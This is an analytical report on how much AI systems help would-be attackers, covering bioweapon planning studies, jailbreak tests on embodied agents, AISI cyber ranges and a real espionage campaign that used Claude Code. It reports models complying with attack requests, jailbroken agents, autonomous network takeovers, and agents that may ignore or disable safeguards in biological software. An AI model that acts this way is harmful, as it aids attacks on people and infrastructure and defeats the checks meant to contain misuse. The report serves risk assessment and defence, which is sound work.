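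Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 52.2% and GPT-5.4 51.9%. The other six models solved less than 20%, and two small ones solved none. Models that discovered more kinds of information generally solved more tasks, but Llama 3.3 70B discovered nearly as many kinds as GPT-5.4 and solved only 19.0%.

The direction of the search also mattered. An agent can search forward, by asking what it can do with the information it has, or backward, by asking what it would need just before reaching the goal. Two of the weakest models made 14 to 17 forward searches for every backward one. Across the ten models, searching backward relatively more often correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.80), although ten is a small sample. Marlow's tester needs to search backward to get the order right. Starting from the server, she finds that she must go through the dispatch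 system, which requires notice.

Liu and colleagues also tested revision by replacing useful tools with faulty ones. Some replacements returned an error message, some silently returned a useless value, and others did a similar but different job. Every task could still be solved by at least one route. When only one route was left, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to around 30%, and to 11.4% if that route was the longest one. Agents had particular trouble when a tool failed without an error message. Prompting them to continue after a wrong answer, up to five times, recovered little of the lost accuracy.

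These results suggest that a model's first plan is a poor predictor of how well it handles setbacks, and that planning help, like explanation, is more useful where failures are obvious.

However, the scores don't measure planning alone. Agents had to choose the right tools and call them correctly, and about half of GPT-5.4 Mini's calls were invalid, so its score of 3.1% partly reflects poor execution. The tasks also come from retail. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so its absolute scores are out of date as a measure of the best models, but measuring the drop between the normal and faulty conditions is still a useful way to test newer ones.

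### Studies that grade attack plans

Researchers can't test an attack plan by carrying it out, so they usually ask experts to grade it. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early exercise of this kind at RAND, which used two unnamed models from summer 2023. Fifteen teams of three researchers played the attackers. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios, which specified the attackers' aims, location, target population and resources.

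In every scenario, one team had only the internet and at least two had both the internet and a model. Most teams were meant to combine experience in strategy, biology and language models. Of three extra teams, all with model access, two had operational experience but little background in biology or language models, and the third knew language models well but had no experience in biology or operations. All teams received written advice on prompting and on getting past safeguards. They could use only English-language sources and could not use print material or the dark web.

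Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws). If B is a plan's biological feasibility and O its operational feasibility, its overall viability is the geometric mean:

viability = √(B × O)

A plan with perfect biology (9) and hopeless logistics (1) gets a viability score of 3, while a plan that scores 5 on both gets a 5. An ordinary average would give both plans a 5, although the first would almost certainly fail.

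Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model. The models produced some troubling answers, but these mostly repeated what was already on the internet. According to a summary by the certification provider AI CERTs, plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64). One model was associated with a gain of 0.12 points and the other with a loss of 0.56. If those figures come from a standard comparison of averages, the data are compatible with a true effect between a loss of just over one point and a gain of about three-quarters of a point. This is evidence against a large benefit from 2023 models, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

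The exercise was too small to support further conclusions. Only four teams worked without a model, and Mouton and colleagues think that differences in the members' skills and approach probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did. AI CERTs reports that the highest score went to the team that knew language models well but lacked the other expertise. Skill in using a model may have made up for that, or one team out of 15 may have done well by chance.

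Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about the limitations of such studies, quotes a much broader conclusion from RAND's announcement of the results, that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The exercise can't support that conclusion. It covered two models and one part of an attack, and Mouton and colleagues say they did not measure how far the models fell short of what such planning would require. The teams could revise their plans for seven weeks but never had to carry them out, so they never faced a failed experiment or a supplier's refusal. The study therefore provides little evidence about how useful a model would be once an attacker ran into such problems.

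RAND later published a contrary assessment. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They call for benchmarks, based on the structure of the task, that test whether a model can guide a user through the main elements of success. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cautions that the two RAND publications used different methods and measured different outcomes. The newer models may well plan better, but the differing conclusions don't establish that.

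Studies of terrorism have tested many more models with much shorter requests. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a 2026 pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. The pilot measured uplift by comparing answers with what a competent person could collect from web searches in a similar time. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond an ordinary search with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. The models complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning by agents and autonomous operations.

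A model can comply with a request and still produce a bad plan, so the two-thirds figure is an upper limit on how often these requests yielded a workable plan on the first attempt. But each test was a single question with no follow-up, so the pilot did not measure help with revising a plan. The Combating Terrorism Center article treats the results as a lower bound on what a persistent user could get.

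An older set of tests used an even looser standard. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites 2,250 trials on five chatbot platforms in July and August 2023, in which 30% of the attack-planning prompts received a responsive and relevant answer. This figure measures how often the chatbots engaged with the subject, and it is not a baseline for the two-thirds in 2026 because the prompts, models and grading all differed.

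Evidence from real attacks is also limited. Several plots and attacks in 2025 involved AI during planning, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* finds little sign that AI improved the outcome beyond what older methods would have achieved. These cases show that attackers ask models for planning help, but nobody can calculate the uplift without knowing what the same people would have done without AI.

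### Whether graders can recognise a workable plan

Nobody can check a grader's score for a weapons plan against the result of following it, so a flawed plan may score well. Mouton and colleagues illustrate this danger with Theranos, a start-up that claimed its blood tests could be widely deployed. The rollout seemed easy only to people who accepted the underlying technology, which turned out to be falsified. RAND's scoring combines biological and operational feasibility so that an attractive operation can't fully compensate for impossible biology, but this doesn't help if the biology experts miss the flaw.

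A count of good choices can overstate their quality even when the right answer is known, as the recount of the DNA task in Hong and colleagues' trial showed. Researchers could correct that count from laboratory notebooks because the participants had done the work, but a panel grading a document has no notebooks to check.

Language models make the problem worse because they write fluent, complete-looking text. Suppose that 10% of plans would work, with or without a model, and that graders approve 90% of these workable plans. Of the plans that would fail, graders approve 10% when people write them alone and 30% when a model has improved the presentation. The approval rate is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% without the model and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36% with it. A study using these grades would report that AI had doubled the share of good plans, although the share of workable plans had not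 changed.

A panel that sees only the first draft of a plan can also underestimate uplift, because a model might add little to the draft but help a great deal with revision. Better graders would miss this too, so researchers would have to give participants a harmless task with similar constraints, introduce setbacks, and see who finished.

### When agents act on their own plans

A simulator lets researchers compare a plan's grade with what happens when the plan is carried out. *AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tested five vision-language models, which process images as well as text, as controllers of an agent in 45 simulated household scenes. The agent received harmless instructions, such as putting an apple in the fridge, and others that would harm the surroundings, the agent itself or a person.

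The study scores three outcomes as shares of all instructions. Plan rejection means the model explicitly refuses. Plan success means the model produces a plan that GPT-4 judges complete and coherent. Execution success means a separate program translates the plan into commands and the simulator carries them out without a critical failure. A vague or incomplete response counts as neither a rejection nor a successful plan.

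| Model | Harmless: planned | Harmless: carried out | Damage to surroundings: refused | Damage to surroundings: planned | Damage to surroundings: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 92.0% | 4.7% | 27.6% | 51.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.5% | 63.8% | 3.6% | 89.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 67.1% | 11.6% | 75.1% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.2% | 70.1% | 2.4% | 74.9% | 22.0% |
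| Grok-2 Vision | 95.3% | 67.3% | 4.2% | 88.4% | 12.2% |

On harmless tasks, GLM ranked near the top for planning, producing acceptable plans more often than three of the other models, but it carried out fewer than one instruction in twenty. Gemini had the highest execution score and, according to the study's table, the lowest planning score. The study's text gives the lowest planning score to GPT-4o instead, so the comparison with Gemini is less secure than the one with GLM.

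Part of the gap comes from the test equipment, because a sound plan can fail if the simulator doesn't support an action or the translation program misreads the plan. But all five models used the same simulator, so its limits can't fully explain GLM's result. GLM may have written plans that a person could follow but the translator could not. Even then, the system that had to act on the plans couldn't use them, just as a senior tester's plan can be useless to a junior one.

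Most models planned damage to the surroundings about as readily as harmless chores, but execution rates fell to 22% or less. The household simulator may not support many destructive actions, so the drop doesn't show that the models became more cautious when it was time to act. For instructions to harm a person, refusal rates ranged from 32.2% for Gemini to 90.0% for GLM, and execution was rare. The exact execution rates are uncertain because the table lists 11.3% for GPT-4o, while Grok's 4.4% is given as the highest in the text.

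*AGENTSAFE* also rewrote the harmful instructions using six known types of jailbreak. The study reports that this significantly reduced refusals, but its averages show a clear reduction only for GLM, and refusals mostly rose for the other models. Successful planning fell for all five models in every category of harm. When asked to damage the surroundings, Qwen planned successfully 89.1% of the time with the plain instructions and 22.5% with the rewritten ones. It refused only 24.7% of the rewritten instructions, so more than half of its responses were neither a refusal nor a usable plan. Disguising a request can evidently make it harder for a model to work out what to plan, at least for models of that generation. A study that counts every response without a refusal as successful help would therefore overstate the planning uplift.

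## Execution uplift and what agents can carry out

An AI system gives an attacker execution uplift when it performs some of an attack's steps itself, so the attacker doesn't need the skill or time to do them. How much work the attacker can hand over depends on how many steps the system completes before a mistake ends the attempt, and on whether a computer can perform the steps at all.

### The agent loop

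A language model on its own only produces text. An agent works by repeating four stages: choose, act, observe and revise. Suppose Marlow Freight's junior tester asks her agent which servers in the agreed scope run outdated software. The model chooses an action by writing a request to run a scanning program. The scaffold acts by starting the program, then adds the output to the model's input so that the model can observe the result. One server hasn't answered, so the model revises its approach and tries that server again later. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost.

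How far the loop can run depends on the agent's tools, permissions and memory as well as the model. The agent needs a tool for each action it attempts and permission to carry it out. Even if it knows how to copy a file, it still needs an account that can open it. Its permissions change during an intrusion, because much of the work is gaining access to more machines. A test lasting several days produces more output than a model can read at once, so the scaffold has to store notes and retrieve the relevant ones. Otherwise, the agent may return to a route that it found closed on the first day. The agent also has to notice when a step has failed, work out why, and try something else.

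An attacker can get more out of an unchanged model by building a better scaffold, so a test with a simple scaffold may understate what the model could do.

### Testing execution with the plan supplied

An agent can fail at a long task because its plan was wrong or because it carried out a good plan badly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated planning errors from execution errors by giving models all the knowledge they needed and the whole plan. Their definitions of knowledge, planning and execution are close to the three kinds of uplift, although they studied models in general, not misuse.

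The task is to keep a running total. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to the total. If "chair" is −5 and "apple" is 17, the model should answer −5 after "chair" and 12 after "apple". The dictionary provides the knowledge and the words provide the plan, so the model only has to execute.

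In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

### From step accuracy to task length

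If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. The length H that it completes half the time satisfies

pᴴ = 0.5

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model completes each step of a task with independent probability p, it completes tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half the time. That length is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999, so raising step accuracy by less than one percentage point makes the manageable task about ten times as long. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 in the formula gives the length that the model completes 80% of the time.

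| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

To manage tasks twice as long, a model must roughly halve its error rate at each step. On a test of single steps, that might only raise accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, so Sinha and colleagues warn that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

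The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the model never recovers from a mistake, so a single mistake makes the whole task fail.

The first assumption failed in the study's own experiments. If Qwen3-32B had kept an accuracy of 99%, it would have had a 50% chance of completing about 69 turns without an error, more than four times as many as it managed. To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Even when every earlier answer in the record was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that a long record reduces accuracy by itself. This drop almost disappeared in the largest models. But when the researchers inserted wrong answers, the more they inserted, the lower accuracy was at turn 100, even in the largest models.

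Sinha and colleagues call this tendency of earlier errors to make later ones more likely self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely next text, because after a series of mistakes, another mistake becomes a more likely continuation. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Removing earlier turns from the record reduced it, so a scaffold can improve execution by controlling what the model rereads.

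Models that reason before they answer don't follow this pattern. The thinking versions of Qwen3, which its developers trained with rewards for success, stayed about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The study also measured how many words a model could add up correctly in a single turn at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the formula's assumptions held, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in every 9,750 steps.

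These models date from 2025 or earlier, and adding numbers is much simpler than attacking a network. An agent with a programming tool could do the sum without error by writing a few lines of code. The task is still informative because a person or model must call the right tool at every step, and because Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents. They consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

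The second assumption, that no error is ever repaired, is usually too pessimistic for an agent. Most failed commands produce an error message and do no lasting harm. If r is the share of mistakes that the agent notices and repairs, its effective accuracy per step is

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r)

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 and corrects a mistake with probability r = 0.9, its effective success rate per step is 0.999. Correcting mistakes therefore increases the length of task it completes half the time from 69 steps to 693, even though it makes mistakes just as often. The calculation doesn't cover mistakes that nobody can undo, such as alerting a guard.

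### Simulated attacks on whole networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" represents a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had also completed "Cooling Tower", a range centred on industrial control equipment. A third range, "Zero Energy", followed in December.

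| Range | Results published | Model | Full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average 16 of 32 steps) |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 (average 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | None |
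| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The seven unfinished runs by the earlier Mythos version must have averaged about 18 steps. An attack that stops there could still do harm, because a human could take over with whatever access the agent has gained.

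If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing 3 runs in 10 would mean a success rate of 96.3% per step, and finishing 6 in 10 would mean 98.4%. The steps certainly differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability could double the number of full runs. The improvement from three to six is weak evidence by itself, because if the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But the Cooling Tower result also favours the newer version, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the later version of Mythos Preview as much stronger than the early one.

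AISI measures shorter tasks separately. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. By the formula above, the error rate per step would have halved at the same pace. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat the trend, but the test could no longer measure by how much. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, though AISI had estimated that each would take an expert at least eight hours. It had a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while agents on the ranges could use up to 100 million and were still improving at that limit.

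Earlier ranges, such as The Last Ones, contained a route that the designers had planted for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no planted route and has stronger security controls. The agents received only an objective, which was to gain administrative control over the research part of a fictional company's network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

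Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This work involves planning and error recovery as well as execution. The step formula assumes a fixed list of steps, so it does not apply to these agents. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

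Twelve successes in twelve attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. All twelve attempts were on one network, so they show that the model is consistent there but not how many other networks it could take over.

The results also don't measure uplift directly. The agents worked alone, and AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker, so the results have no baseline. An unaided novice would probably have almost no chance on such a network, so the uplift for a novice could be nearly as large as the model's own success rate, provided the novice could set up the agent and get around the safeguards that AISI had switched off.

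### What a network without defenders leaves untested

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defensive tools or active defenders, and an agent faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alert. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to incidents.

In an undefended network, an agent can make many mistakes and still succeed. If attempts are independent, a model that finishes 3 runs in 10 has a 97% chance of finishing at least one of ten attempts. In a defended network, the first failure may alert defenders, who would then be watching for the next nine attempts. Recovering from mistakes within a run is also harder. Suppose each conspicuous action has a 1% chance of leading a defender to notice the agent and shut it out. That risk compounds, so half of all attempts would be over within about 69 such actions, however good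 the agent is at repairing its technical errors. Long runs also give defenders more time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted most of a day.

Evidence about stealth is mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate sets of cyber tasks. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting weaknesses, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. Models can therefore improve at intrusion without a similar gain in stealth. However, when AISI ran agents against a test copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product did not flag any of their activity. Even limited skill at evasion may be enough against an organisation that relies on a product like that.

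Irregular also saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but the two may mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy had one important Windows protection switched off because it did not work well in the simulation, and its systems lacked the latest security updates. It was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

The first stage of the attack remains largely untested as well. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the attacker already has access to the network. Zero Energy was supposed to begin further out, but a configuration error let the agents reach internal systems directly, though without login credentials. AISI describes this as a position of "assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The next version will test agents from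 both outside and inside the network.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes similar limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation and provide no evidence of a model evading a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The absence of defenders in the test is therefore less reassuring for a company with no security team of its own.

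### What attackers have used agents for

Records of actual misuse show what attackers choose to delegate to AI. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to the MITRE ATT&CK list.

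Preparation was the most common use, with about 69% of the accounts using Claude to develop attack capabilities, nearly always malicious software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network. In terms of the Marlow example, most of these attackers wanted the script and then ran it themselves.

Four in five of the accounts used an agent, Claude Code, but their risk scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of accounts that used the chat interface or connected their own software.

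Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, another 35 reflect how far the model and its interface could enable the harm, and the remaining 30 reflect actual or potential impact. The average score was 46.8 overall and 56.4 among accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, the technique that was the strongest marker of high risk. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27), explaining about 7% of the variation.

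Anthropic chose the accounts, designed the score and did the scoring. Claude graded the attackers' technical skill, and Anthropic's classifiers supplied part of the impact score. Leaving out technical skill hardly changed the ranking, so Claude's grading probably did not produce the main result. But the score also counts potential impact, which is higher for someone moving through a victim's network than for someone still writing malware. Some of the link between lateral movement and risk may therefore come from how Anthropic built the score.

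The 6.5% figure is also limited because Guru and colleagues included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and that had left enough detail to classify. Their sample leaves out attackers who escaped notice and anything the banned attackers did by hand or with another company's model. The score also doesn't measure uplift, because it has no baseline.

Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Requests to develop tools became less common, while requests to find accounts inside a network and to automate the removal of data became more common.

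### GTG-1002

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the attacker behind an espionage campaign that the company reported in November 2025. The attacker compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques in the campaign. The median account in their study used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so the number of techniques doesn't explain the score.

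The attackers used an AI agent to carry out steps that human operators would usually perform. They built a scaffold that connected Claude Code to freely available penetration-testing tools, so that the model could run the tools and read their output. The agent mapped the targets' systems, entered through a weakness in a public-facing server, collected credentials and used them to move further into the network. It adapted when it met infrastructure it had not been told to expect. It then gathered and compressed the data the attackers wanted.

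The humans gave strategic direction and controlled the final transfer of the stolen data to their own machine. Guru and colleagues suggest that the humans kept the most consequential decisions for themselves. If so, they acted as managers, and the model acted as an operator rather than an adviser.

Unlike the ranges, the campaign also involved real targets with whatever defences they had. But it is a single case, and Anthropic does not say in its account how often similar attempts failed. The attackers were also able to build and run a capable scaffold, so the case provides little evidence of what a novice would have achieved with the same model.

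### Steps that software cannot perform

In a computer intrusion, an agent can choose each step, carry it out, check the result and revise the plan, all in software. In a laboratory, it can still choose steps and revise the plan, but a person has to handle the liquids and often has to check the result too. As long as a person does this work, the agent provides planning uplift rather than execution uplift, and success still depends partly on that person's tacit knowledge.

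In the part of biology that takes place on a computer, an agent could remove the need for expertise in using existing tools, without any advance in the science. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief published in July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists what using specialised biological software requires: choosing the right program, preparing its inputs, writing scripts, interpreting the output and linking several programs together. An agent could do all of this. According to the brief, evaluations such as one that RAND published in June 2026 indicate that agents can already manage initial tasks in selecting and operating several of these tools. The brief also predicts that agents will help experts by searching more possible designs than people could examine by hand.

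Such work still produces a file. Cloud laboratories, where customers order experiments remotely and automated equipment performs them, could narrow the gap between the file and the physical result. An agent that can place the order and read the measurements can run an experiment without a person doing the lab work. The Frontier Model Forum thinks agents may soon coordinate workflows that include planning experiments, interpreting data and improving the next attempt. It adds that agents could reduce the practical burden of an attack by managing tasks and adapting plans, even if the underlying science stayed just as hard.

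These forecasts come from a body whose members are AI developers and are based on conversations with experts. The brief reports no case of an agent running a harmful project through an automated laboratory. Even with automation, an agent would have far fewer chances to repair its mistakes in physical work than in computer work, because each failed experiment may still take days and use up materials. Its accuracy at each step therefore matters more.

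Physical work also passes through other organisations, such as companies that make DNA to order, which can screen orders whether a person or an agent placed them. The Frontier Model Forum counts this screening among the chokepoints that could stop misuse later in the pathway, and it recommends extra authorisation, logging and human review for higher-risk workflows. It has less confidence in safeguards built into individual biological programs, because recent experiments suggest that agents may ignore or disable them. Upgraded screening tools have detected some dangerous sequences that AI had rewritten or that arrived in fragments, but developers will have to keep adapting the tools as design methods improve.

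## Why a gain in one kind may not make an attack succeed

An attacker who gets much better at one part of an attack may still fail because of another. The stage that most limits the chance of success is the bottleneck, and help with anything else adds little until something relieves it. A simple model shows how little:

success = knowledge × planning × execution

Each factor is a probability. Knowledge is the chance that an attacker has the necessary facts right. Planning is the chance that an attacker with the right facts makes a workable plan, and execution is the chance that an attacker with a workable plan carries it out.

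### The model with invented figures

Suppose a novice scores 0.5 for knowledge, 0.4 for planning and 0.02 for execution. The table shows how different kinds of AI help would change the result.

| Help from AI | Knowledge | Planning | Execution | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| Better knowledge | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.76% |
| Better knowledge and planning | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.7% |
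| An agent that improves only execution | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 12% |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 51% |

Better explanations almost double the novice's chance of success, but the gain is only 0.36 percentage points. Even with perfect knowledge and a perfect plan, the novice would succeed 2% of the time. An agent that improves only execution raises the chance of success thirtyfold.

The same explanations help more once the agent is doing the work, raising the chance of success by 10.8 points, from 12% to 22.8%. A developer could therefore test a model's explanations and correctly find almost no uplift, but that finding would be out of date as soon as another company released a capable agent.

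Other attackers have other bottlenecks. A skilled operator who plans badly might start with a 5.7% chance of success (0.95 for knowledge × 0.1 for planning × 0.6 for execution). Raising her execution to 0.9 increases that chance to 8.6%, while raising her planning to 0.9 increases it to 51%.

Execution can also improve suddenly, because a small gain in accuracy at each step makes a long attack much more likely to succeed.

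### Where the multiplication misleads

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure for cyberattacks, with one probability for each phase. Each probability is conditional on the success of all earlier phases, so the multiplication is exact, and errors come from the estimates of the probabilities. The model does not adjust the probabilities to the attacker's skill, and it neglects correlation between phases.

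Multiplying the average success rates for knowledge, planning and execution can greatly underestimate how often attacks succeed if the same people tend to be good at all three. Suppose half of all would-be attackers have a 90% chance of succeeding at each part, and the other half have a 10% chance. The average for each part is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. The true success rate is 36.5%, because nearly all the successes come from the stronger half. A researcher who measured each part in a separate group of people and multiplied the averages would get 12.5%.

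With an agent, the factors are even harder to separate. The 12% in the table applies if the agent works from the novice's own facts and plan. An agent that follows a human's instructions step by step does this, but most agents choose their own steps and bring their own knowledge. A novice who hands over the whole task gets the agent's scores on all three factors, so the result could be much closer to 51%. An expert who does the same could get a worse result if the agent plans less well than she does.

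UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that agents' performance on two cyber ranges rose by about the same amount each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget by a given factor. So an attacker may be able to improve the whole attack chain by paying for longer runs, without finding out which part is weakest.

Multiplication also assumes that every part is essential, but an attacker who has alternatives can fail on one route and still succeed by another. Anterola and colleagues treat entry to a network this way, since an intruder might either deceive an employee or exploit a software weakness. If the two routes worked 20% and 30% of the time, independently of each other, at least one would work 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% of the time. An AI system that helps with only one route can then relieve the bottleneck at entry.

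Finally, the model gives the chance of success per attempt, but the number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try. If 100 novices each have a 0.4% chance, the expected number of successes is 0.4. If the chance rises to 12%, the expected number is 12, and if the better odds persuade another 200 people to try, it is 36. Murray and colleagues include this effect by modelling the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the probability of success and the damage per attack. In seven of their nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across scenarios. Their experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts than about the probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, but it also suggests that nobody knows much about how many people easier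 attacks would attract.

### The same hacking challenges with chatbots and with agents

RAND has tested both chatbots and agents on the same set of hacking challenges, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, the participants with AI used chatbots such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. AI access made little measurable difference to completing whole attack chains.

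AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the chatbot gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, a boost across all the tasks. Participants in both groups did the work themselves, so this use of "execution" differs from the sense in which an AI system performs the steps.

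Onboarding uplift can be large and still hardly affect the final result. Suppose AI raises the share of novices who get past the first stage from 40% to 80%, but only 5% of those who do can finish the rest. The completion rate then rises from 2% to 4%. In groups of 78 people, about the size of RAND's, roughly two people would finish without AI and three with it, a difference far too small to detect.

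Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. These comparisons also leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, the figures understate how much time it saved.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for the whole set totalled less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when programs stopped responding. In the earlier trial, almost nobody completed the harder challenges, even with eight hours to work on them.

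This is the pattern the bottleneck model predicts if execution was holding the participants back. But the two studies can't establish that, because at least three things changed between them:

- **The models.** Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are newer than the chatbots in the trial, and probably give better explanations and plans as well.
- **The interface.** The chatbots gave advice, while Claude Code ran commands and read the results.
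- **The human role.** In the trial, novices and technical users tried to solve the challenges. In the retest, researchers supervised an agent.

The second study also had no control group. Its researchers knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognise when a program had stopped, whereas a novice might not. They acknowledge that some non-technical people may still find Claude Code daunting to install, but note that a chatbot can help.

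A trial could separate the causes by randomly assigning novices to use either an old or a new model, as either a chatbot or an agent. If novices with the new chatbot still failed and those with the old agent succeeded, the interface would be the main cause. If the new chatbot was enough, better knowledge and planning would explain more of the change. Until someone runs such a trial, the retest is strong evidence that the whole system can now solve these challenges, but weak evidence about which kind of uplift made the difference.

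Sperisen and colleagues also saw one agent save time and money by using progress that a different model had made on the target system. If an agent at Marlow Freight finds an account that an earlier intruder left open, it can skip the stages that led to that access. A failed attack can therefore make the next one easier, and a company that repairs only part of the damage may leave later attackers a way past the bottleneck. This also complicates testing, because an agent seems faster and cheaper than it is if a previous agent has already done some of the work.

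Sperisen and colleagues conclude from these results that novices may soon be able to exploit many systems that lack security updates, if they can't already. This is plausible for unmonitored systems, but the challenges had no active defenders, and the study did not measure how much AI might help defenders.

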